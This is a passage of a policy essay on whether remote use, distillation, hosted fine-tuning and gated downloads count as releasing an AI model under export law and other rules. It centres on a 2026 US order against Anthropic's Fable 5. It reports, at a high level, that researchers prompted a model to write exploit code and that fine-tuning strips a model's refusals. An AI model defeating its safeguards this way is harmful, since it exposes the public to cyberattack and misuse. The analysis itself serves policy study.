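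A law could require developers to provide a certain depth of access and let an independent body decide which researchers get it. This would be more workable than requiring deep access for everyone who calls themselves a researcher, which would be reckless because some of them would be trying to steal the model. Researchers could work with the model on the developer's servers, so no more people would need to hold the weights.

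Such a law would also have to settle what researchers may publish. Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers share their most sensitive information only with trusted researchers who promise to keep it secret, and acknowledged that this could keep some results from being published. Details of a model's architecture may deserve that protection, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to a dangerous flaw that a researcher finds using those details. If the developer alone decides what counts as sensitive, it can still stop critics from publishing, even when the law forces it to give them access.

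## Whether remote use transfers a model

Researchers and customers who use a model on its developer's servers never receive a copy of it. US export regulators long treated such use as a service rather than a transfer of technology. On 12 June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic served both models remotely and did not share the weights. The order makes sense as an export control only if using a model transfers it, or some of the technology in it, to the user.

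### The order and its reversal

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

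Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow, the vulnerabilities were minor, and other public models could find them too.

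The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of securing it after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

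On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also tested whether other models could produce the technique's most worrying result, the code for exploiting a vulnerability. All of them could, including Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

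The government restricted another developer's models without an export order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, and that OpenAI did so. The government can make such a request without deciding what counts as an export.

Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology start-up and Anthropic customer, challenged the order by suing the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued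 that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export regulations.

No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Since the order is no longer in force, the court may find it has nothing left to decide, although courts sometimes hear such cases when the government could do the same thing again.

### Export, deemed export and release

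The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was the first to cover every foreign national in the world.

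Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, quotes the two kinds of transaction the letter restricted: "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, and "release of the model" to a foreign national. Neither phrase mentions prompts or answers, so the letter banned ordinary use only if providing an answer counts as one of those transactions.

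Sending an item out of the country is an export in the ordinary sense, even if the item is not a physical object. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long treated both transferring software code abroad and offering software for download abroad as exports.

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. The definition covers source code, the version of a program that people write and can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

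Release is the hardest of the three terms. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Suppose an American company makes design software that needs a licence for export to France. Showing the source code to a French engineer working temporarily in its Boston office would be a deemed export, but only letting her run the finished program there would not. Emailing the program to her in Paris would be an ordinary export. If she instead uses the program from Paris through a browser while it runs on a server in Boston, BIS has traditionally not treated that as an export.

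In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the Export Administration Regulations do not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. Its advisory opinions took a similar view of hosted software, as long as foreign users could not download the program and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also did not restrict access through applications and APIs.

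### The argument that use is a release

To justify a ban on foreign use of Fable 5, Commerce needs an argument with roughly these premises:

1. The model is an item that the EAR cover.
2. Commerce may require a licence for that item by letter.
3. A person who sends the model a prompt and receives an answer thereby receives the model's technology.
4. If the recipient is a foreign person, that is an export or a deemed export.

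The model's weights fit well within the regulations. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat them as technology, as BIS did in the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal of that rule does not by itself remove them from the EAR.

Commerce's power to act by letter is less certain in this case. Commerce cited a section of the regulations on military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted users from every country. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit for a new AI model.

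The argument depends mostly on the premise about prompts and answers, which is its weakest. As Harvard Law Review points out, a user of Fable 5 sees only the text it returns, not its weights, architecture or source code. If potential access to technology is not a release, it is hard to see how a user releases a model's weights to themselves by asking it to correct a spreadsheet. Even giving a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

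Rozenshtein objects that export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software that stays on its owner's servers. He is more open to a control on the weights themselves, but this would have applied only to people with access to them, such as Anthropic's foreign employees, and might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce nevertheless seems to have treated access and export as the same thing. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), says that safeguards are in place for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. It allows this access by removing the need for a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the model to them, "including deemed exports". Nothing suggests that these partners were about to receive the weights.

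A narrower version of the argument concerns a model's outputs. The EAR define technology as "information necessary" for, among other things, the development or use of a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some outputs of an AI model. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, the explanation could be controlled technology even though a machine wrote it, and the user would clearly have received it.

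This version avoids the problem of the unseen weights, but it covers only dangerous answers, and most of what people ask a model for has nothing to do with controlled items. The order named the two models and no category of output, and a dangerous answer does not exist until a user asks for it. Commerce would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the few dangerous answers. That defense depends on how well the filters work. Anthropic's tests count against the ban, since foreigners could get the same code from models that Commerce had not restricted.

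One can also argue that export controls, given their purpose, should take account of remote use. If a foreign intelligence service can use Mythos 5 to find software flaws, it may matter little to the United States that the weights are in an American data centre. Reddie describes what crosses the border in such a case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

 

But it is a reason to write a rule about access, and it does not change what "release" means in the existing rule. The effect of the order also suggests that remote use does not transfer a model. Anthropic ended everyone's use of both models in a few hours, which it could not have done if three days of use had given its customers the models. In the terms used to compare forms of access, the customers had reach but no possession, and their access was fully revocable. They kept only the text of the answers they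 had already received.

Other laws might support a restriction on access more directly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services", which shows that the government can restrict a service explicitly when it intends to. Those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars controls on "informational materials". Legion argues that this protection applies to Fable 5. Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can rely on the Treasury's interpretation of the Treasury's powers to broaden the meaning of "release".

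### Whether a served model can be "published"

The Harvard essay also calls the exception for published items, in § 734.7 of the regulations, a plausible defence for Anthropic. It describes the exception as covering software that has been "widely disseminated". Fable 5 was on general sale, so it was widely available in the everyday sense.

The exception does not apply, however, because its wording requires that the public can get the technology or software itself and pass it on. Anthropic's customers could buy answers from Fable 5 but could not obtain the model, so they could not pass it on. A subscription counts as publication when it gives subscribers the information in question, as a journal does. If selling answers were enough, running a chat service would let Anthropic send Fable 5's weights to any laboratory in the world without a licence. Mythos 5 is even further from the exception,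 because the public could not use it at all.

The exception creates a difficulty for Commerce. If each answer revealed Fable 5's technology to the user, Anthropic was offering that technology to any member of the public who would pay. That looks very much like publication, and published technology is outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms restrict further dissemination because they forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. But this restriction does not obviously limit dissemination, since customers may still show the answers to others. The theory that use is a release is therefore easier to defend for Mythos 5, with its few selected users, than for Fable 5, which any member of the public could pay to use.

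### Distillation

The best argument for treating remote use as a transfer is that customers can distill a model without access to its weights. They send it a very large number of questions and train a model of their own on the answers.

The arithmetic shows why it works. Suppose the original model gives the next token v the probability p(v), and the new model gives it q(v). Training on the original's answers reduces the average of −ln q(v) over the tokens that the original produces. That average is

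−Σ p(v) ln q(v) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) + Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

The first term on the right does not depend on the new model, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. Any reduction in the average therefore brings the new model's predictions closer to the original's, even if the two models have different architectures and share no weights.

In practice, a model trained on another model's answers matches it imperfectly. A small model may be unable to imitate a large one, and the training improves it only on questions similar to those the customer asked. The cost can still be modest. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $15,000, plus the price of the questions.

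Distillation gives the customer possession of a model, though not of the original. The developer can watch for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts that send them, but it cannot take back the answers or the model trained on them. A developer that serves a model to the public therefore has less control over the model's capabilities than over its weights.

Not every use of a model is a release. A lawyer in Lyon who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract extracts nothing that would help anyone rebuild the model. Distillation takes a long series of questions and then a separate training run, so a rule against it could limit the volume of use or control the resulting model without banning all foreign users. BIS chose to control the resulting model, through the synthetic-data provision of the AI Diffusion Rule.

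American officials have become more concerned about distillation since the order. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

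Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side offered a measurement, and both have an interest in the answer. Benchmark results give some support to the second view, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the programming test DeepSWE, and imitation alone would not normally take a model past the ones it imitates. However, Moonshot could have combined distillation with other training, or learned from a stronger model.

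### Fine-tuned models that stay and fine-tuned models that leave

Under BIS's older opinions on hosted software, fine-tuning a model on a closed service is probably not an export, because the customer does not receive the model. A customer in Germany who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's cloud gets a name for the new model but no weights or adapter. Providing a software licence key would matter under those opinions, but a licence key normally unlocks a copy that the user has, and the model name and account password do not.

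If Commerce were right that use is a release, hosted fine-tuning would be a release too, because the customer then uses the result. Fine-tuning would add little to the argument, because it reveals no more of the weights than a prompt does. It does let customers remove a model's refusals, which makes dangerous outputs more likely and so strengthens the case for controlling some outputs.

The training data can raise a separate export question. An American engineering company might fine-tune a hosted model on controlled drawings and manuals, then let its foreign staff query it. If the model's answers reproduce the controlled information, the company may have released its own technology to those staff. The provider's model is then only a means of delivering the information, much like an email system.

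Downloads differ from remote use because BIS counts making software available for download abroad as an export. An adapter downloaded from Thinking Machines' service Tinker completes a model whose other weights are already public. Neither the customer nor Thinking Machines necessarily needs a licence, since no control-list entry now specifically covers weights, and an adapter that its owner publishes without restrictions would normally fall outside the EAR altogether. But a download is a transfer that the regulations could control if BIS decided it was dangerous enough.

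Downloading an adapter for a secret base model would not transfer the model, but it would reveal the dimensions of the weight matrices it modifies. In low-rank adaptation, the product of the adapter's matrices B and A must have the same dimensions as the original matrix W, so anyone who has B and A can tell how many rows and columns W has. Adapters for every layer would disclose part of the model's architecture, which is closer to a release of technology than any number of ordinary answers.

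The location of the weights does not settle every case either. If engineers at a foreign company could inspect the weights under one of Microsoft's planned Azure-only licences, they would see the technology itself, even if the files never left an American server. So would a foreign researcher with white-box access to a closed model's weights. A developer could therefore make a deemed export by giving one visiting researcher this access, even if serving the model to millions of foreign customers involved no deemed export.

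### New rules on remote access

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would, if enacted, extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing rules do not cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

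The main objection to the June order is that use is not a release. The bill would remove that objection, because remote access could then need a licence even without a release. The bill would not settle which models to control, so for a model such as Fable 5, Commerce would still need to establish that the technology is controlled and decide which users need a licence.

BIS's rule of November 2026 also concerns remote access, but to the computing power of advanced "chips and servers" (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left such rentals outside the controls.

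The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain companies. It covers companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors. Operators have to add up the capacity of linked data centres, so they cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Operators that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

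The requirement applies to the chips and to related software and technology, whatever model runs on them. BIS had in mind customers such as a Chinese company that rents a thousand processors in Malaysia to train its own model, not one that sends a few prompts to a hosted American model. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote use but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. That position is still the best guide to how the regulations treat models, although Commerce departed from it in June and has not explained when it might do so again.

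## Where each form of access should be placed

Customers who use or fine-tune a model on its developer's servers don't receive its weights, while people who download it after filling in a form do. Existing legal tests of availability mostly follow this distinction. One argument against it is that hosted fine-tuning exposes the public to the same dangers as a release. Another is that an approval form keeps downloadable weights from being widely available.

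### Five cases under the existing tests

Suppose one developer offers fine-tuning of a closed model to anyone who signs up and pays, as OpenAI did until May 2026. Another offers it only to approved customers, as Microsoft does with GPT-5. A third lets people download its weights after they fill in a form and are automatically approved, and 100,000 people do. A fourth gives its weights to 20 vetted laboratories under contracts that forbid sharing. A fifth gives its weights only to approved applicants, who are forbidden to share them, but someone leaks them to a public website.

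The table applies the NTIA's definition, the US export test and the EU's open-source exemption to these cases. Entries marked "Inferred" are readings of the general wording that no regulator or court has confirmed for such a case. The EU column covers only models without systemic risk, because the exemption never applies to models with it.

| Case | "Widely available" (NTIA) | "Published" (US export law) | EU open-source exemption |
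|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning, open sign-up | No | No (inferred) | No |
| Hosted fine-tuning, approved customers | No | No (inferred) | No |
| Gated weights, 100,000 automatic approvals | Yes (inferred) | Yes if holders may share copies, otherwise no (inferred) | Yes if the licence qualifies and the form only verifies users |
| Weights at 20 vetted laboratories | No | No | No |
| Gated weights after a leak | Yes (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | No (inferred) |

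Hosted fine-tuning fails every test, however many customers it has, because they never get the model itself.

Weights offered through the automatic form count as widely available because the form turns nobody away. This was already true on the first day, when only a handful of people had them. The number of downloads does not decide the classification, and 100,000 lies between the thresholds of 10,000 and one million that the NTIA suggested in 2024 but never adopted.

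The export test depends more on the licence, because a ban on redistribution probably stops a model from qualifying as "published". *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, oversimplifies when it states that every open-weight model, including Llama and DeepSeek, automatically qualifies.

Leaked weights fit the NTIA's concern about files that nobody can recall, but a leak probably does not count as publication under export law. The difference makes sense because publication lifts an export control. If a leak counted, a company could escape a licence requirement by guarding its files badly.

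A "yes" has different consequences in each of the three columns. The NTIA's plan would have subjected widely available weights to monitoring and perhaps restrictions. Under export law, publishing a model frees it from control, and under the AI Act, the exemption spares its developer some paperwork. Someone who thinks the law should treat hosted fine-tuning as a release therefore has to specify which law. If export law counted hosted fine-tuning as publication, it would lift controls on a closed model because customers can strip out the model's refusals, which is surely not what critics of fine-tuning want.

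### Hosted fine-tuning as a form of release

The argument for counting hosted fine-tuning as wide availability rests on the purpose of the NTIA's definition. The agency was concerned about released weights partly because the public can use them without safeguards. The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed that customers can also remove a hosted model's refusals with a small training file. If anyone can become a customer, the public can get the capability without the safeguards, so on this view it matters little that the weights stay on the provider's servers.

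In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote that fine-tuning access brings closed models "closer" to open ones in risk, then "much closer", and near the end that customising closed models results in "the same risks". Their experiments support the weaker wording, because removing refusals was cheap for both kinds of model. The risks would be the same only if nothing the host does after training could make a difference.

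*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that deploying any fine-tunable model is equivalent to also deploying its "evil twin", which is equally capable but has no safeguards.

Neither group proposed a new legal meaning of availability. Henderson and colleagues wanted policymakers to focus more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, and less on whether a model is open or closed. Counting a fine-tuning service as a release goes further than that recommendation.

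The risk from an unprotected capability can depend on who holds the weights and whether access can be revoked, as well as on who can use it. If ten people remove a hosted model's refusals and the provider closes each account after ten days, they get 100 days of use in total. If the same ten people held the weights and used them for two years, they would get 7,300 days. These figures are invented, but the difference could be large for harms that grow with use, such as running a fraud with thousands of victims. It may not matter at all for someone who needs a single dangerous answer, because closing the account doesn't take back the answer.

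Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals and share the result with many others, as the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face show. A customer who removes a hosted model's refusals can share only access to their own account. That use still goes through the provider's servers, where heavy or unusual traffic may attract attention. Most people who want an unprotected version would have to train their own and get it past the provider's checks.

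Whether fine-tuning gives the public an unprotected model depends on what the provider's checks catch. Researchers obtained harmful answers from hosted models through the ordinary API, so their safeguards did not stop this at the time. A provider can improve its safeguards for every customer at once, but it can also miss a malicious customer for months. Being able to monitor customers reduces harm only if the provider does so and acts on what it finds. In one test, an automated auditor caught just over half of the harmful jobs, which is useful but well short of the control a provider might claim.

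Closer inspection reduces privacy for honest customers. Henderson and colleagues wrote that closed models might become easier to protect, but that this could mean letting companies automatically inspect all their customers' data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records has a good reason to object. Providers can offer less privacy the more they rely on inspection to show that their service is safer than a download.

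The premise about the public holds for open sign-up but not for approved customers. If Microsoft admits only companies with a plausible use and a verifiable identity, most people can't get a fine-tuned GPT-5. But an approval requirement alone is weak evidence that access is restricted, because a provider can approve almost everyone who applies. Microsoft has not published how many applicants it refuses.

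The argument does show that hosted fine-tuning differs from ordinary use of a model, because only fine-tuning lets a customer change what the model is disposed to do. The existing tests treat the two alike, but this difference justifies separate duties, such as checking the training data and testing the fine-tuned model. Henderson and colleagues also recommended telling customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and giving them tools to restore those safeguards. Both measures would help a company that weakens a model's safeguards by accident, and neither requires calling the service a release.

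Treating hosted fine-tuning exactly like a release could do harm. If a provider faced the same restrictions whether it hosted the weights or published them, it would gain no legal advantage from keeping the power to correct its mistakes.

### Whether a gate keeps weights from the public

The argument for distinguishing gated downloads from release is that gated weights are not public. A developer that requires applications can refuse an applicant, gives its weights to named people who have accepted its terms, and has a list of everyone it admitted. On this view, the weights are available to a defined group, much as a company's internal documents are available to its staff.

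The comparison with staff fits the 20 laboratories reasonably well, because the developer chose them for what they do and they promised to keep the weights to themselves. It does not fit the 100,000 people who filled in an automatic form, because anyone who wanted the model could get it that way. Such a form records how widely the model spreads but does not limit that spread.

Once a group has the files, the main difference between a group of 20 and a group of 100,000 is how likely the weights are to leak. Twenty careful holders may keep the weights within the group for years, but a leak is almost certain among 100,000.

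Gated weights that fall between these extremes should count as "widely available" unless the developer turns people away for reasons connected with the risk and forbids those it admits to share the files. If the developer would accept any ordinary adult who fills in the form truthfully, the weights are open to the public in practice. If the people it admits may share the files, rejected applicants can lawfully get a copy from one of them.

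This test improves on Castro's distinction between automatic and individual approval, because a reviewer who accepts everyone has the same effect as automatic approval. But the test requires evidence that outsiders lack. A developer that wanted the benefit of a gate could publish how many people applied, how many it refused and on what grounds, without naming anyone.

Gates that pass the test can still fail later. If someone leaks the weights held by the 20 laboratories, the public has them, whatever the contracts say. The classification should therefore change on the day of the leak. If it depended only on what the developer did, the weights would still be classified as restricted, and a government relying on that classification might keep planning as if only 20 laboratories had the model. Changing the classification need not make the developer liable for the leak. A court or regulator can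 judge separately, from the contracts and security arrangements, whether the developer took enough care.

Reach is also a poor measure of danger when a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and keeps them secret. The weights are not widely available under any of the tests, yet the theft may be worse than a public leak because defenders may not know about the stolen copy, whereas they could study a model that everyone has.

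### How long the difference lasts

How a closed model is classified matters less if people can soon download an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using benchmark scores compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By its estimate, the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

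These delays are close to or below the shortest estimates of the "policymaking runway" that commenters gave the NTIA in 2024.

Because of the delay, the classification of most hosted fine-tuning today hardly affects marginal risk. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have both been out for more than a year, so someone who wants an unprotected model of that quality can probably download one without having to deceive a provider's screening system. The classification would matter far more if a developer offered fine-tuning for its newest model, because nobody could download an equivalent for several months.

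Those months can be valuable. If a new model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, its developer can tell the software's maintainers, who can fix it before criminals have a comparable tool. The benefit depends on what defenders do with the time. Six months is long enough to repair many programs, but not to replace old equipment in every hospital or power station.

The estimates are also averages, and the delay varies widely between tasks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's uneven benchmark results show. An average delay of three months could mean a year's delay, or none, for a particular dangerous skill. Both estimates concern models that people can already use, so they don't measure the distance to models that companies have built but not released.

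A short delay is not a good argument for publishing a leading model's weights. The delay exists because the leading developers have not published theirs. If one of them did, the delay would fall to zero, and any danger in the newest model would reach everyone at once. A short delay can therefore make the treatment of the newest models urgent even while it makes the treatment of old ones unimportant.

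Restrictions in one country also have limited reach. According to an essay in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the US order against Anthropic. The licence was permissive, and Z.ai advertised that any company could download the model and run it on its own hardware. The essay calls this "the market's reply". Z.ai could hardly have built the model overnight, so the order did not cause the release, but it did give foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that no government could switch off.

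Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for weights that are already public, but only at the right chokepoints. The weight file is a poor chokepoint. Computing power is a better candidate for the largest models, though controlling it will help less as developers fit the same capability into smaller models.

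### Three possible rules

Lawmakers have at least three options. They could treat a model as released when anyone outside the developer's control has its weights. They could instead treat it as released when the public can use its capabilities without safeguards. Or they could avoid a single line between serving and release, and base the developer's duties on the five properties.

| Case | Possession decides | Function decides | Duties depend on the five properties |
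|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning, open sign-up | Not released | Released if customers can defeat the safeguards | Screen data, test tuned models, monitor use |
| Hosted fine-tuning, approved customers | Not released | Not released if approval is selective | The same, and keep records of approvals |
| Gated weights, 100,000 automatic approvals | Released | Released | Before release, test the model with its refusals removed |
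| Weights at 20 vetted laboratories | Released | Not released | Require secure storage and report leaks |
| Gated weights after a leak | Released | Released | Warn the government and likely targets |

The possession rule is the easiest to apply because a developer knows before it acts whether anyone else will hold a complete copy, and new ways to defeat the safeguards do not change the answer. The rule also draws the line where mistakes become irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress this irreversibility of released weights in *Beyond the Binary*.

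This rule treats giving weights to 20 laboratories the same as giving them to 100,000 strangers. A developer might refuse to share weights even with careful researchers, since doing so would count as a release anyway. Taken literally, the rule would also count Microsoft's delivery of MAI-Thinking-1 to the hosting company Baseten as a release. It also does not cover hosted fine-tuning. Adding reach to the rule, so that only possession by the public counts, solves the problem with the laboratories. The resulting definition is close to the NTIA's but adds a clear test for gates.

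The drawbacks increase if being "released" means that a developer needs a licence. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. An essay in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would make developers check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, points to a further loss, since open models help defensive tools spread, including to organisations that can't get into a trusted-access programme. These are objections to restricting open weights, not to using possession to decide which models to test before release.

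The function rule tracks the harm most closely. It would cover a fine-tuning service that lets anyone remove a model's refusals, but not one whose safeguards work. This would give providers a reason to improve their screening, which the possession rule does not.

But nobody can apply the function rule reliably. Lawmakers would have to decide how often an attack must succeed, how much skill it may take and how harmful the answers must be. The rule could start to apply to a service when someone publishes a new technique and stop applying days later when the provider blocks it, so the developer could not know at launch whether the service would be covered. Ordinary chat services would have the same problem, because clever prompts can also defeat safeguards. Under a strict version of the rule, Fable 5 would have become "released" when Amazon's researchers found their technique, although its weights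 never left Anthropic's control.

Standard tests would not settle the matter either, since they can miss misconduct that only certain prompts bring out.

Under the third approach, each property would give the provider specific duties. If customers can modify a model, the provider would have to check their training files and test the models they create. If the provider can see how a model is used, it would have to monitor for serious misuse and report what it finds, with limits on what its staff may read. The ability to revoke access would be useful only if the provider had a working procedure for shutting a model down quickly. A widely used service would need more of all these measures, because a problem that rarely affects any one user will occur often among a million.

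Treating access as possession would move the developer's duties to before release. The developer would have to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and test what the model can do without them. Murphy and colleagues recommend a demanding version for any model that people can fine-tune, in which the developer makes a formal case that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. That seems right for weights that 100,000 people can download. For a hosted service, a regulator could reasonably accept good screening and a tested way to shut the service down as part of the case.

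The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) offers a partial model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, drafted it as a federal statute. In lawsuits over harm from AI, courts would consider a model's "distribution mode" and whether anyone had "material control" of the system when the harm occurred. Neither factor would create a presumption for or against liability. A person or company would have material control only if they had both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system's operation in the situation that caused the harm.

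This definition separates some cases well. A developer that forbids a use in its licence has some legal authority over people who download the weights, but it cannot stop them in practice, so it lacks material control. A provider of hosted fine-tuning usually has both legal authority and material control. The customer may also have material control, and under Ball's draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. A court could then ask what the customer put in the training file and what the provider did to check it.

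The draft's list of distribution modes is less helpful because it names open weights, open source, hosted inference and distribution on a device, but not hosted fine-tuning. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add hosted fine-tuning. But a judge who assumed it was just another hosted service would overlook the customer's ability to change the model.

Graduated duties also have drawbacks. The five properties can't be added up, so a regulator would have to decide whether a closely monitored service with a million customers needs more precautions than 20 laboratories that nobody monitors. Small developers might struggle with the paperwork. If most of the duties concern monitoring, the rule could also encourage developers to publish their weights, because a developer can't monitor published weights and would avoid those duties. The tests before a release therefore have to be demanding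 enough that hosting a model is no more burdensome than releasing it.

Even so, graduated duties suit the five cases better than a single dividing line. "Widely available" can keep its narrow meaning of weights that the public can get, which covers leaked weights and weights behind automatic gates but not hosted fine-tuning or weights held by vetted laboratories. Providers of hosted fine-tuning would still have duties because of what customers can do to the model, and the laboratories would have duties because they hold the weights.

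### Rules that start from capability

Another approach is to regulate powerful models however people get access to them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* supports this for open weights. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. Regulators would not have to decide which models are available, but they would still need a definition of release, or something like it, to establish which event triggers a developer's duties.

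The US government's 2026 framework gives no public guidance on where each form of access should be placed. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The June executive order behind it says that none of its provisions authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The order lists publication and release separately, which suggests that a company can release a model without publishing its weights, but the passage does not define either word.

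The government's conduct also supports this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had at first limited to trusted partners. The weights stayed with OpenAI throughout, so in practice OpenAI needed approval for wider reach. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", citing the pressure on OpenAI after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI described its own decision as a response to a request.

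The think tank describes the covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. If the framework follows that description, a model that needs review in June may no longer be covered the following spring, once newer models surpass it. The developer could then offer fine-tuning or publish the weights without a new review. That is sensible if equally capable models are already available to download, but less so if the model is still unusually good at one dangerous task.

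The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further in defining its terms. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. This threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability. The Act defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

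This definition gives clearer answers than the tests of public availability. Both kinds of hosted fine-tuning are deployment, since customers use and modify the model. A gated download is also deployment, even if only one customer is approved. Giving the weights to 20 laboratories is not deployment if they are mainly evaluating the model, but it probably is if they use it for research on something else. A leak is probably not a new deployment, because the developer has not made the model available to the public. The bill treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which developers would have to report.

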